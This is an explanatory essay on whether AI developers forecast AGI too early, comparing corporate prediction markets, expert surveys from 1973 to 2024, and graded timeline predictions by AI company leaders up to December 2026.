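In the 2000s, Google began running prediction markets in which employees bet on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, such as launching a product on time. A contract paid out if the company met the goal, so a price of 0.70 implied a 70% chance. Employees traded in an artificial currency that bought raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 a quarter in total. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) compared these markets with similar ones at Ford and at Koch Industries, an American conglomerate.

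Prices in Google's prediction markets were biased towards outcomes that were good for Google. According to an account of the research quoted on the blog of Inkling Markets (2008), a seller of prediction market software, the bias was stronger for things that employees controlled, such as whether a project would finish on time. Koch's markets were mostly about things outside the company, such as commodity prices and elections, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz found them well calibrated from the beginning. This fits the idea that people are most optimistic about their own work, but the difference may also be due to Koch hand-picking its traders while Google let anyone trade.

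Members of a project's team and their friends made about 10% of the trades in Google's prediction markets, and they were more likely than other traders to bet on optimistic outcomes. They may have believed in their projects, or they may have wanted to impress the managers who could see the prices. Their trades were not systematically profitable or unprofitable. Software engineers who had been at headquarters for longer were less optimistic than other traders and made more profit. They knew the company well but had fewer professional reasons to favour any one project.

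In an earlier analysis, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) found that new employees were also on the optimistic side, and that the prediction markets were more optimistic on days when Google's shares were rising.

Of the findings in these studies, the one about new employees comes closest to testing for the selection effect. If people join a company partly because they think it will do well, new employees should start out more optimistic than established staff. But inexperience would produce the same pattern. Google advised its teams to set goals that they would meet only 65% of the time, and new employees may not have known how often teams missed them. The traders were also betting on Google's success, so the result doesn't show that technology companies attract people who expect technology in general to advance quickly.

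The optimism bias in Google's betting markets disappeared by the end of the period studied. Experienced traders bet against it and profited, while less skilled traders tended to drop out. At one company meeting, a senior executive acknowledged that traders had been extremely harsh about a plan to hire a senior manager, which Google had failed to do for six quarters in a row. The company changed its plans for the new team and made the hire that quarter.

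Forecasts of AGI lack this kind of correction. A trader at Google learned within three months whether a goal had been met, and could then try again on the next one. A developer who forecasts AGI for 2032 has to wait until then to learn whether the forecast was right. If the developer leaves the company earlier, there may be nobody there who remembers the forecast.

### Experts who expected too little

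Energy technology is the clearest case of experts underestimating the pace of progress. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared earlier cost forecasts for six technologies with actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from specialists, who gave ranges of likely costs. Others came from simple models that extended past trends, assuming that costs fall by a fixed percentage either each year or each time cumulative production doubles.

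Both methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. The specialists did worse than the models, with ranges that contained the actual cost less often and middle estimates that were further off. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policies and market forces had changed the energy sector in ways that past data didn't reflect. Many of the specialists presumably wanted clean energy to become cheap, so wanting a technology to succeed doesn't always lead people to expect it too early.

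Individual builders have made the same mistake. In a 1908 speech, Wilbur Wright said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. He had made the prediction after a disappointing season of glider tests, and people may give too much weight to their latest result. The Norwegian programmers seemed to do this too. They gave more pessimistic estimates after a task had overrun, though differences between the tasks could also explain this.

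The physicist Leo Szilard recalled that in 1939 his colleague Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a remote possibility and, when pressed, put the chance at 10%. Fermi led the team that produced the first one in December 1942. This is weak evidence that Fermi was too pessimistic, because events with a 10% chance sometimes happen and he hadn't given a date.

Anecdotes like these survive because the builders succeeded. Few people record the doubts or the optimistic forecasts of inventors whose machines never flew. The anecdotes prove that someone can be close to a breakthrough and still think it is far away, but they can't show how common that is.

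Experts can also forecast their own subject better than laypeople do. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026) asked 127 professional economists and 6,200 German households to predict the results of an experiment on education policy. The households were much less accurate. Careful reasoning and more effort improved their predictions, but not to the economists' level.

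### When insiders are early and when they are late

Insiders' forecasts are most consistently optimistic for projects they run themselves. The clinical investigators, the software companies and Google's project teams all forecast their own work, and all tended to predict early completion or success. The energy specialists forecast the costs of whole industries. Those costs depended on many competing firms, government support and global demand, so a delay at any one company had little effect.

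The record from trials and software is therefore a good reason to expect an AI company's next model later than the company predicts. Forecasts of when anyone in the world will build AGI are more like the energy forecasts, because large investments could speed up progress in a way that past trends don't capture. The comparison is imperfect because solar panels already worked and only needed to become cheaper, whereas nobody has yet built AGI.

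Insiders also seem to judge technical results better than the practical steps surrounding those results. The investigators' average forecast was 16 percentage points too high for the treatment's benefit, 36 for recruitment and 59 for completion on time. Tichy's explanation for specialists' optimism also emphasizes putting inventions to use. Forecasts of when AI will do most office work should therefore be too early more often than forecasts of when a laboratory will demonstrate the ability, because office use also depends on customers, regulators and older software. Self-driving cars, for example, have had a long wait between demonstration and wide use. But adoption can also exceed expectations, as it did in energy, where rising production helped bring costs down.

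Trial investigators predicted too often that they would finish on time, and Google employees predicted too often that they would meet a goal. Both groups wanted the outcome they predicted, so these studies can't show how much of the error came from hope and how much from planning mistakes. They also can't show how dread of AGI would affect a forecast.

### Mixed panels and reference classes

Tichy recommends that forecasting panels include a fair mixture of people with different degrees of expertise, types of knowledge and employers. This reduces a bias that only one group has. Suppose ten specialists expect a technology in 8 years and ten other experts expect it in 14, so the panel's average is 11. If the technology takes 14 years, the panel's error is half the specialists' error. But if it takes 8, the specialists were right and the panel's forecast is three years too late. Tichy's comparison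 of groups can't show which group is right, so the case for a mixed panel depends on studies that checked forecasts against outcomes.

A mixed panel also doesn't correct an error that all its members share. Adding university researchers to a panel from AI companies would help if selection or financial incentives made the companies' forecasts too early, but not if everyone in the field relied on the same misleading measure of progress.

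Reference-class forecasting applies the outside view by starting from the record of similar projects, and it doesn't depend on finding people with the right mixture of views. *From Nobel Prize to project management* recounts that in 2005, after a study of inaccurate demand forecasts for public works, the American Planning Association recommended that planners use the method alongside their usual ones for non-routine projects.

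Clinical trial investigators would have forecast completion dates and recruitment more accurately by using historical averages. Among 7,327 other registered trials, 27.3% had finished on time. Always giving that figure as the chance of finishing on time would have scored 0.14, where lower is better, compared with the investigators' 0.52. The same method would have scored 0.26 on recruitment, compared with their 0.38. On whether the treatment would work, the investigators did no better than the historical average.

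An AI company can easily adjust its own project estimates for past delays. If its last ten models took an average of 1.3 times as long as planned, a 10-month plan for the next one becomes an estimate of 13 months. The spread among the ten shows how uncertain that estimate is. If three of them took at least twice as long as planned, the company should take seriously the chance that this one will need 20 months or more.

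AGI has no such list of earlier projects. Extending a trend is one substitute, and in energy it was more accurate than the specialists, though it still overestimated costs when conditions changed. The next project may not resemble the ones used to predict it, which can make forecasts based on past records too late and insiders' forecasts too early.

Managers can at least learn which of their colleagues tend to predict dates that are too early. In the programming study, a person's previous errors were a better guide to their next estimate than their confidence or a personality test. An AI company that recorded each employee's forecasts of training times, test scores and release dates could learn within a year or two how to adjust that person's short-range forecasts. However, someone whose forecasts about next month's work are reliably too early may not make the same error about AGI.

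## Surveys that compare AI developers with other people

Researchers have polled AI experts about human-level machines for half a century, and some of the polls separate the people working most directly on AGI from other respondents.

### Polls from 1973 to 2013

In 1973, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked experts working in or around the field when AI would reach the level of an adult human. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, which Stuart posted on behalf of the researcher Kaj Sotala, reports that nobody chose five years, one chose ten, 16 chose 20, 20 chose 50, and 26 chose more than 50. The median of the 63 answers was 50 years, so working in AI in 1973 didn't necessarily mean predicting an early date.

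Stuart compared these answers with a database of predictions that experts had chosen to publish, and the published predictions were more optimistic. The comparison is only suggestive, because the answers come from a single poll with coarse options and the database covers other years.

AI Impacts found the gap of about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in a collection of published predictions assembled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Futurists gave slightly earlier dates than even the AGI researchers, but the collection has only six statements by futurists since 2000, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, people can predict very early dates without building AI themselves.

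In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups by what year they thought there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The answers below come from their paper *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016).

| Group | Median year for 10% | Median year for 50% | Median year for 90% | Mean year for 50% |
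|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at AGI conferences | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 2073 |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 2092 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 2097 |
| Authors among the 100 most cited in AI | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 2072 |

The AGI group's median date for a 50% chance was eight to ten years earlier than the other groups' medians. But the Greek researchers gave the earliest dates for a 10% chance, and the most-cited authors' mean date for a 50% chance was a year earlier than the AGI group's. The means are so late because respondents could choose any year up to 5000, and a few distant answers raise an average a lot. The standard deviation of the 50% dates within each group was between 110 and 200 years, so a ten-year difference between medians is small compared with the disagreement within groups.

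The gap was also about half as wide as in MIRI's collection. One possible reason is that MIRI's predictors had volunteered their dates, whereas Müller and Bostrom surveyed whole groups. This is only a guess, because the two sources cover different people and years.

### Recent surveys and company leaders' dates

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) describe the 2022 and 2023 rounds and compare them with the first. Their definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's. It requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and respondents had to consider feasibility, not adoption.

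Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, which gives Fᵢ(t), that person's probability that HLMI will be feasible by year t. They then averaged the curves of all n respondents,

F(t) = (1/n) × [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)],

and looked up the year in which the average reached 50%. In 2023 that year was 2047. It isn't exactly the date of the middle respondent, because someone who is very unsure spreads their probability over many decades and still counts in the average.

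The latest survey round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports a 50% date of 2042. Respondents' expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in the latest round.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, polls a standing panel of experts and also superforecasters. Superforecasters have a proven record in scored forecasting tournaments but usually have no expertise in the subject. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median AGI date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The institute counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

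Those dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts gave that a median chance of 80%, and their median date if it happens is 2050. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so the panel's date for an unconditional 50% chance must be later. The 40% figure is rough because medians from different questions don't combine exactly.

In early 2025, company leaders gave timelines of two to five years, or 2027 to 2030. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts at almost the same time gave a date 12 to 15 years later than the leaders did. The institute's panel gave a date at least 20 years later than the leaders did, but its members answered more than a year after the leaders spoke, and by then the leaders may have changed their estimates.

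According to Portfolio, members of the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the panel's forecasts. The median expert thought generative AI would assist 18% of US working hours by 2030, compared with 10% for the median member of the public. The same experts expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

Company leaders usually expect the fastest progress, followed by experts and then the public. The one exception in the figures above is that the superforecasters, who are outsiders, gave a slightly earlier AGI date than the experts. The experts also disagree widely among themselves. In a 2025 round that Sarma and colleagues describe, a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less.

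### Company and university researchers in the same survey

A few chief executives are not a representative sample of the thousands of people who work for them. It is better to compare company and university researchers who answered the same question in the same month, but published survey results rarely include that comparison.

Grace and colleagues recorded whether respondents worked in industry or academia, but they published that split only for how good or bad high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be, not for when it would arrive. The two groups gave almost the same answers, with a median 12.75% chance of an extremely good outcome in industry and 10% in academia. Both groups gave a median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome and, on a separate question, a median 5% chance of human extinction.

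Grace and colleagues say only that most of the personal characteristics they checked had no significant association with the dates people gave. Years in the field and number of citations made no significant difference. Selection might make answers vary with years in the field, for example if people who lose faith in fast progress drop out. But the comparison rests on about 200 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The anonymised answers are public, so someone could try the missing comparison by employer.

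The one clear difference in dates was geographical. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

Identical forecasts from company and university researchers would be weak evidence about the companies trying to build AGI, because "industry" includes anyone who publishes AI research from a bank, a carmaker or a chip firm. Suppose one in ten industry respondents works at a leading AI company and expects AGI 15 years sooner than everyone else. The industry average would then be only a year and a half earlier than the academic one, and a survey could miss that difference because the answers vary so widely.

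*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports another survey, which asked 111 AI professionals when they would like AGI to be built. AI safety researchers mostly wanted it eventually but not soon, while industry staff varied more. Only about 18 respondents worked in industry and about 10 in AI safety. A survey that also asked the same people when they expect AGI could test whether wanting it soon leads people to predict earlier dates.

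### How much the wording matters

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys estimate dates for both HLMI, which concerns every task, and the "full automation of labor", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Jobs consist of tasks, so anyone who expects machines to manage every task by some date should expect them to manage every job at about the same time, but respondents have never given similar dates for the two.

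| Survey | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2137 | about 76 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

These differences are several times larger than the gap between company leaders and surveyed researchers. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes them. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate probably brings obstacles to mind and leads people to give later dates, much as thinking about delays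 may have done for the observers in the planning fallacy experiments.

The researchers also asked about the same event in two ways. A randomly chosen half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and the other half estimated how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023, the first half's forecasts reached a 50% chance after 17 years and the second half's after 34. Because the versions were assigned at random, the 17-year gap can't come from one half being more hopeful or better informed. It is nearly as large as the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in MIRI's collection.

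A company leader who names a year is answering something like the first version of the question, so the closest match in the 2023 survey is about 2040, not the combined figure of 2047. Part of the apparent gap between leaders and survey respondents therefore comes from their answering different questions.

In a third method, respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human level the area had covered in that time. Someone who had seen a quarter of the distance covered in five years would need 20 years for the whole distance, so 15 more to finish. Grace and colleagues projected the time for the whole distance at the observed pace and got a median of 19 years. This assumes steady progress, though 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area. The result is close to the 24 years respondents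 gave when asked directly about HLMI and far from the 93 years for full automation of labor. That is some reason to take the HLMI answer more seriously, although one area reaching human level is not the same event as machines doing everything.

People who cite the results also mix up definitions. Sarma and colleagues describe the 69-year difference using a definition of HLMI as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical human. That wording is Müller and Bostrom's, and respondents in 2023 saw a different definition. The mistake hides a change in forecasts. The groups polled in 2012 and 2013 gave median dates between 2040 and 2050 for machines that could do most professions, while by the end of 2024 researchers gave 2042 for machines that could do every task.

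*Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian site Playtech, reports an October 2026 online poll of 103 AI researchers by Cybernews. The poll used a looser definition of AGI, as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% said such a system already exists, 24.3% expected one within two years and 19.4% expected one in three to five years. The median respondent therefore expected AGI around 2030, close to what company leaders had been predicting.

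The poll is small, and its answers are not entirely consistent. Only 19.4% of respondents said current methods are enough to reach AGI, fewer than said AGI already exists. Slightly more than half (52.4%) thought reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

In a 2025 poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The poll measured belief in a method rather than expected dates, so it doesn't establish that academics disagree about timelines with developers whose companies rely on scaling. A respondent could doubt that scaling alone will be enough and still expect AGI soon, if they also expect someone to find the missing idea.

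### Who answers, and who is never asked

Surveys can mislead if the people who answer have different views from those who don't. In 2023, 15% of the researchers AI Impacts reached took part. In December 2024, the share fell to 10%, or 2,052 people. AI Impacts then removed those it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

In *FAQ*, Grace defends the method of the surveys she has led. The invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, which gave recipients little basis for deciding to take part because of their opinions. Her team offered $50 for a survey that took about 15 minutes. Of the people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end. She adds that a larger recent survey of AI researchers had a response rate of only 4%.

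The 5% who gave up partway can't have shifted the median much. If all of them would have given later dates than everyone else, the true median would be at the 53rd percentile of the answers instead of the 50th. The same calculation gives no useful limit for the 85% who never answered. If every one of them expected HLMI later than every respondent did, the true median would be later than any date in the data. That scenario is absurd, but it means that defending the survey requires evidence about the people who didn't respond.

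Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had responded to their survey and 589 who hadn't. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, the largest difference they found. Researchers from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average. Since those educated in Asia gave earlier dates, Grace and colleagues conclude that a representative sample would expect AI sooner.

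Correcting for who responded would probably change the average forecast only slightly. People with first degrees in Asia made up about 39% of those who answered the HLMI question in 2023. If they should have been 46%, and they expect HLMI 11 years sooner, the average moves by less than a year. Suppose also that a quarter of the non-respondents worked in industry, which would put the share among respondents at about 15%, and that people in industry expected HLMI ten years sooner than academics. Correcting their share would also move the average by less than a year.

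There is less reason to worry that the sample was full of enthusiasts for the subject, because only 7.6% of respondents had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive. But this also means that most of the experts surveyed are experts in something else, such as computer vision or optimisation, and may never have worked out a date before taking the survey. Only 10% said they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the timing, although respondents' dates were spread across a century.

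AI Impacts may never have invited the most relevant people to take its survey. It finds respondents through conference and journal papers, and leading AI companies now publish fewer of these. Portfolio notes that the survey team thinks researchers at those companies are probably under-represented. A higher response rate wouldn't fix this. The survey is therefore more useful as a picture of the wider field than as evidence of what developers believe.

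### Dates that people volunteer

Company leaders usually give their dates in interviews, essays and speeches, while other researchers give theirs in surveys. AI Impacts lists several reasons to expect volunteered predictions to skew early. A book is more alarming if it gives a date ten years away rather than a century away, so authors and publishers prefer the earlier date. People also like to say things they think others don't believe yet, which favours very early and very late dates over ordinary ones.

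The way people record predictions can have the same effect. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist, and Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The MIRI collection included Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but not Kapor's, although both were forecasts. It also contained several predictions of exactly 70 years, from people who had apparently had to choose between AI within 70 years, much later or never. Whoever compiled the data had counted only the first answer as a prediction. If the question had mentioned 30 years instead, the same people might have been recorded as predicting AI in 30 years.

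AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys and found that the surveys' median dates were less than a decade later. This is a very rough estimate from old data. It also compares different people, so the gap includes any real differences between those who speak in public and those who answer surveys.

A correction of that size could account for much, but not all, of the 12-to-15-year gap between company leaders and the 2024 respondents. It may be too large for this case, because journalists ask the heads of large AI companies for a date whether or not they want to give one. A leader with a late date is therefore less able to stay silent than someone deciding whether to write a book about 2050. Leaders still have an incentive to say something exciting when asked.

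### Which group is mistaken

The 11-year difference between researchers educated in Asia and those educated elsewhere is nearly as wide as the difference between company leaders and surveyed researchers. Few people would attribute it to universities teaching optimism or pessimism. The two groups may have read the question differently, work on different problems, or know different things. The survey doesn't show which group's estimate is more accurate, and it offers no more evidence about developers. The developers' gap looks like bias because they are known to have money and careers at stake, but that knowledge comes from outside the surveys.

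How forecasts change over time is more informative than the gap between developers and other people on any one day. If developers' early dates reflected better information, other people's dates should move towards them as results become public, and those of AI researchers in general have. Their 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. In the fourteen months between the first two surveys, ChatGPT was released and AI systems did things that many of the researchers had not expected so soon.

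But their other answers moved much less. For 32 specific tasks in both surveys, the expected date came forward by only one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved back. Of the 18 tasks that respondents dated in the 2016 survey, 15 had moved later by 2023, while HLMI had moved 14 years earlier. If respondents had based their HLMI dates on the progress they expected in particular skills, the two sets of dates should have moved together. However, distant dates have more room to move than near ones, and respondents may have learned that general progress could come without AI mastering each of those tasks in turn. They may also have been influenced by that year's widespread talk about AI, including from company leaders. In that case, the two groups' dates would converge without either becoming more accurate.

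Both groups could be wrong. If AGI arrives in 2035, the forecasts company leaders made in early 2025 will have been five to eight years too early, and the forecasts from researchers surveyed a few weeks before them will have been seven years too late.

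## What AI developers predicted and what happened

Surveys can show that developers and other people disagree, but finding out who was wrong requires comparing forecasts with what happened. Developers have publicly predicted dates for AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed.

### How to grade a prediction

Grading a prediction requires the speaker's exact words, the date, the stated probability, and a way to decide the result. Public predictions rarely come with all of these. A leader who says that something "could" happen by 2026 hasn't ruled anything out, and people who repeat the remark tend to drop the "could". Often only the company that made the prediction can judge it, because nobody else can see the data.

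Judgments of forecasters' accuracy depend as much on which predictions are chosen as on how they are graded. People remember bold predictions, especially failed ones, and would have been less likely to quote cautious forecasts from the 1960s. The best-known quotations from that period come from people who expected human-level AI much sooner than the median expert in Donald Michie's 1973 poll.

A complete record avoids this problem. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. Of the 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. These aren't AI developers' forecasts, so they can't show whether developers are biased, but an AI company could keep the same kind of record. It would need to add a probability to each forecast, because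 a 48% hit rate is excellent if the forecaster gave each event a 48% chance but poor if they thought the events were nearly certain.

Pace, the predicted wait divided by the actual wait, is a simple measure of error for dated predictions. An event predicted to take two years that takes three has a pace of 67%. A pace above 100% means the event came sooner than predicted. If the event hasn't happened yet, the time elapsed so far determines the maximum possible pace. A five-year forecast still unfulfilled after eight years has a pace of at most 63%, and that maximum falls until the event happens. Pace makes a six-month forecast comparable with a twenty-year one, much as Kahneman and Tversky suggested comparing development projects by percentage overrun.

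### From the first AI programs to self-driving cars

Herbert Simon, who helped write some of the first AI programs, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. They still can't after 61 years, more than three times as long as he predicted. In 1957, he and his colleague Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years, four times as long, before IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

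Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Writers more often quote a bolder prediction, which *Life* magazine attributed to him in 1970, that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. The 1967 prediction is more reliable evidence because he wrote it himself, and it was also much too early.

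Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiology was partly right, but the career advice he based on it was bad. Hinton, who was then dividing his time between Google and the University of Toronto, told a conference that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. He added that it might take ten, which most retellings leave out. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists. In 2025, Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had been talking only about analysing images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Software can match specialists on some image-reading tasks, but a radiologist's job also includes deciding which scans to order and talking to other doctors.

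Developers of self-driving cars made many forecasts, and most were too early. In 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience the cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a ride service without safety drivers to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020. If that counts as fulfilling the forecast, it took about eight years instead of five. Ford said in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in large-scale ride services by 2021, but in 2022 it shut down the company that was developing the technology.

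Elon Musk was much further off. In late 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years, and in 2019 he said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Nearly every year from 2015 to 2025, he gave a date no more than a year or so away. Tesla started a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat.

Ten missed forecasts of the same event are not ten independent errors. But Musk knew the result of each forecast before he made the next one, and he kept making the same mistake, which is better evidence of bias than any single miss. It is evidence about only one person, though, and a list of famous failures would include him several times.

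By the spring of 2025, Waymo was selling more than 250,000 robotaxi rides a week in several American cities, and Chinese companies were running their own services. The cars still work only in areas that their operators have chosen and prepared. A 2015 prediction that a car would soon drive itself through a city was therefore wrong by a few years, but a prediction that cars would soon drive themselves everywhere has still not come true.

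### Predictions since 2023

The table lists predictions that leaders of AI companies have made since 2023 and what had happened by December 2026. It includes some that came true, but it's only a selection, so its share of misses doesn't measure how often leaders are wrong.

| Speaker and date | Prediction | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, August 2023 | In an hour's conversation, AI could seem like a generally well-educated person in two or three years | August 2025 to August 2026 | Probably right, though nobody had agreed on a test |
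| Elon Musk, xAI, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human, "probably next year, within two years" | April 2026 | Missed on an ordinary reading |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | The first AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Right for programming, otherwise mostly early |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta, January 2025 | AI that can work as a mid-level engineer, probably in 2025 | End of 2025 | Early; in July 2026 he said agents had advanced more slowly than he expected |
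| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | June to September 2025 | Missed for code in general; disputed for Anthropic |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | Open |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that can work out novel insights, likely in 2026 | End of 2026 | Right, at least in mathematics |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | A goal of an automated AI research intern by September 2026 | September 2026 | Achieved, by OpenAI's own measurements |

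Amodei's forecast about code was the most precise of these, but he didn't say whose code he meant. Anthropic reported that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its products in May 2026. If the share was still below 90% then, 14 months after the forecast, progress was at most 43% as fast as he predicted. Yet Amodei had said in October 2025 that the prediction was already true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. He and Anthropic may have counted differently. In June 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) claimed only that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. Six months was far too short for the forecast to come true across all the world's programmers.

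OpenAI's AI research intern was a target, and Altman said when he announced it that the company might totally fail to reach it. Missing a deliberately ambitious target, like those Google's teams set, isn't a forecasting error, and meeting a target doesn't prove that OpenAI forecasts well. OpenAI also chose the definition of an intern, which is a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is a considerable achievement, but many people would expect a human intern to need less help.

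The clearest success in the table is Altman's forecast of novel insights. According to TheZvi's *AI #196*, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, in November 2026. Anthropic wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and later shortened it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Few people outside the companies would have called this likely when Altman made the forecast.

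### Whether "powerful AI" is arriving on time

Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 matters most for timelines, and that period is only now arriving. The company defined powerful AI as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering, and that can work on their own for days or weeks. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would satisfy the definition for mathematics, but it would not be evidence about a system's ability in biology or its ability to run a long project without supervision.

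*Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Clark told an audience at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank that "the singularity is here". He meant that AI had begun to speed up scientific discovery itself. The claim can't be graded, because nobody can say what observation would prove it wrong. The $44 trillion in the headline is what the US economy would produce in 2030, about 43% more than now, in an extreme scenario by Anthropic's economists. That figure is easier to check, but the scenario isn't a forecast, so a smaller economy in 2030 wouldn't count against it.

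In his June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely if the trend linking computing power to capability continued for "only a year or two longer", which means between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The midpoint of the predicted range has therefore moved from about January 2027, 22 months after Anthropic's earlier statement, to about December 2027, 18 months after the essay. The expected wait fell by only about four months in the 15 months between the two statements. The comparison is rough because the ranges are wide and the second statement is conditional, but it suggests that the predicted date is moving later.

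Critics had noticed a similar pattern before. Amodei spoke of two or three years in 2023 and of 2026 or 2027 in February 2025, which was again about two years away. One critic, thinking of Musk's record on cars, suspected that technology executives keep postponing their predicted breakthroughs so that they always stay the same distance away. The reply was that Amodei had described two different systems. The first would sound educated for an hour, and the second, which he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter, could do original research. The reply is fair, and it is why the table counts the first forecast as probably right. But it doesn't explain the slip between March 2025 and June 2026, because Amodei used the same definition both times.

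Not every developer keeps pushing back their predicted date. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote in 2011 that he expected human-level AGI around 2028, and in 2023 he still gave it a 50% chance by that year. Musk's dates for AGI have also slipped less than his dates for cars. In 2020 he expected AI to be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In January 2026 he said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, or by the end of 2027 at the latest. His date had moved back by about two years in five and a half. This doesn't show that either man is right, since what they predicted hasn't happened, but a bias that affected all developers equally would make all their dates slip.

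### Grading *AI 2027*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's major predictions and finds three on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two open and two too early to judge. The scorecard is one person's judgement, but it states in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

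The other forecast has been graded in much more detail, mostly by its own authors. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario in which AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had left OpenAI a year earlier, so the forecast draws on an insider's experience but isn't a company's own.

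The title misled many readers about what the authors expected. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot when a forecast has a long tail. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 5% in 2030 and smaller chances for each year after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total reaches 50%.

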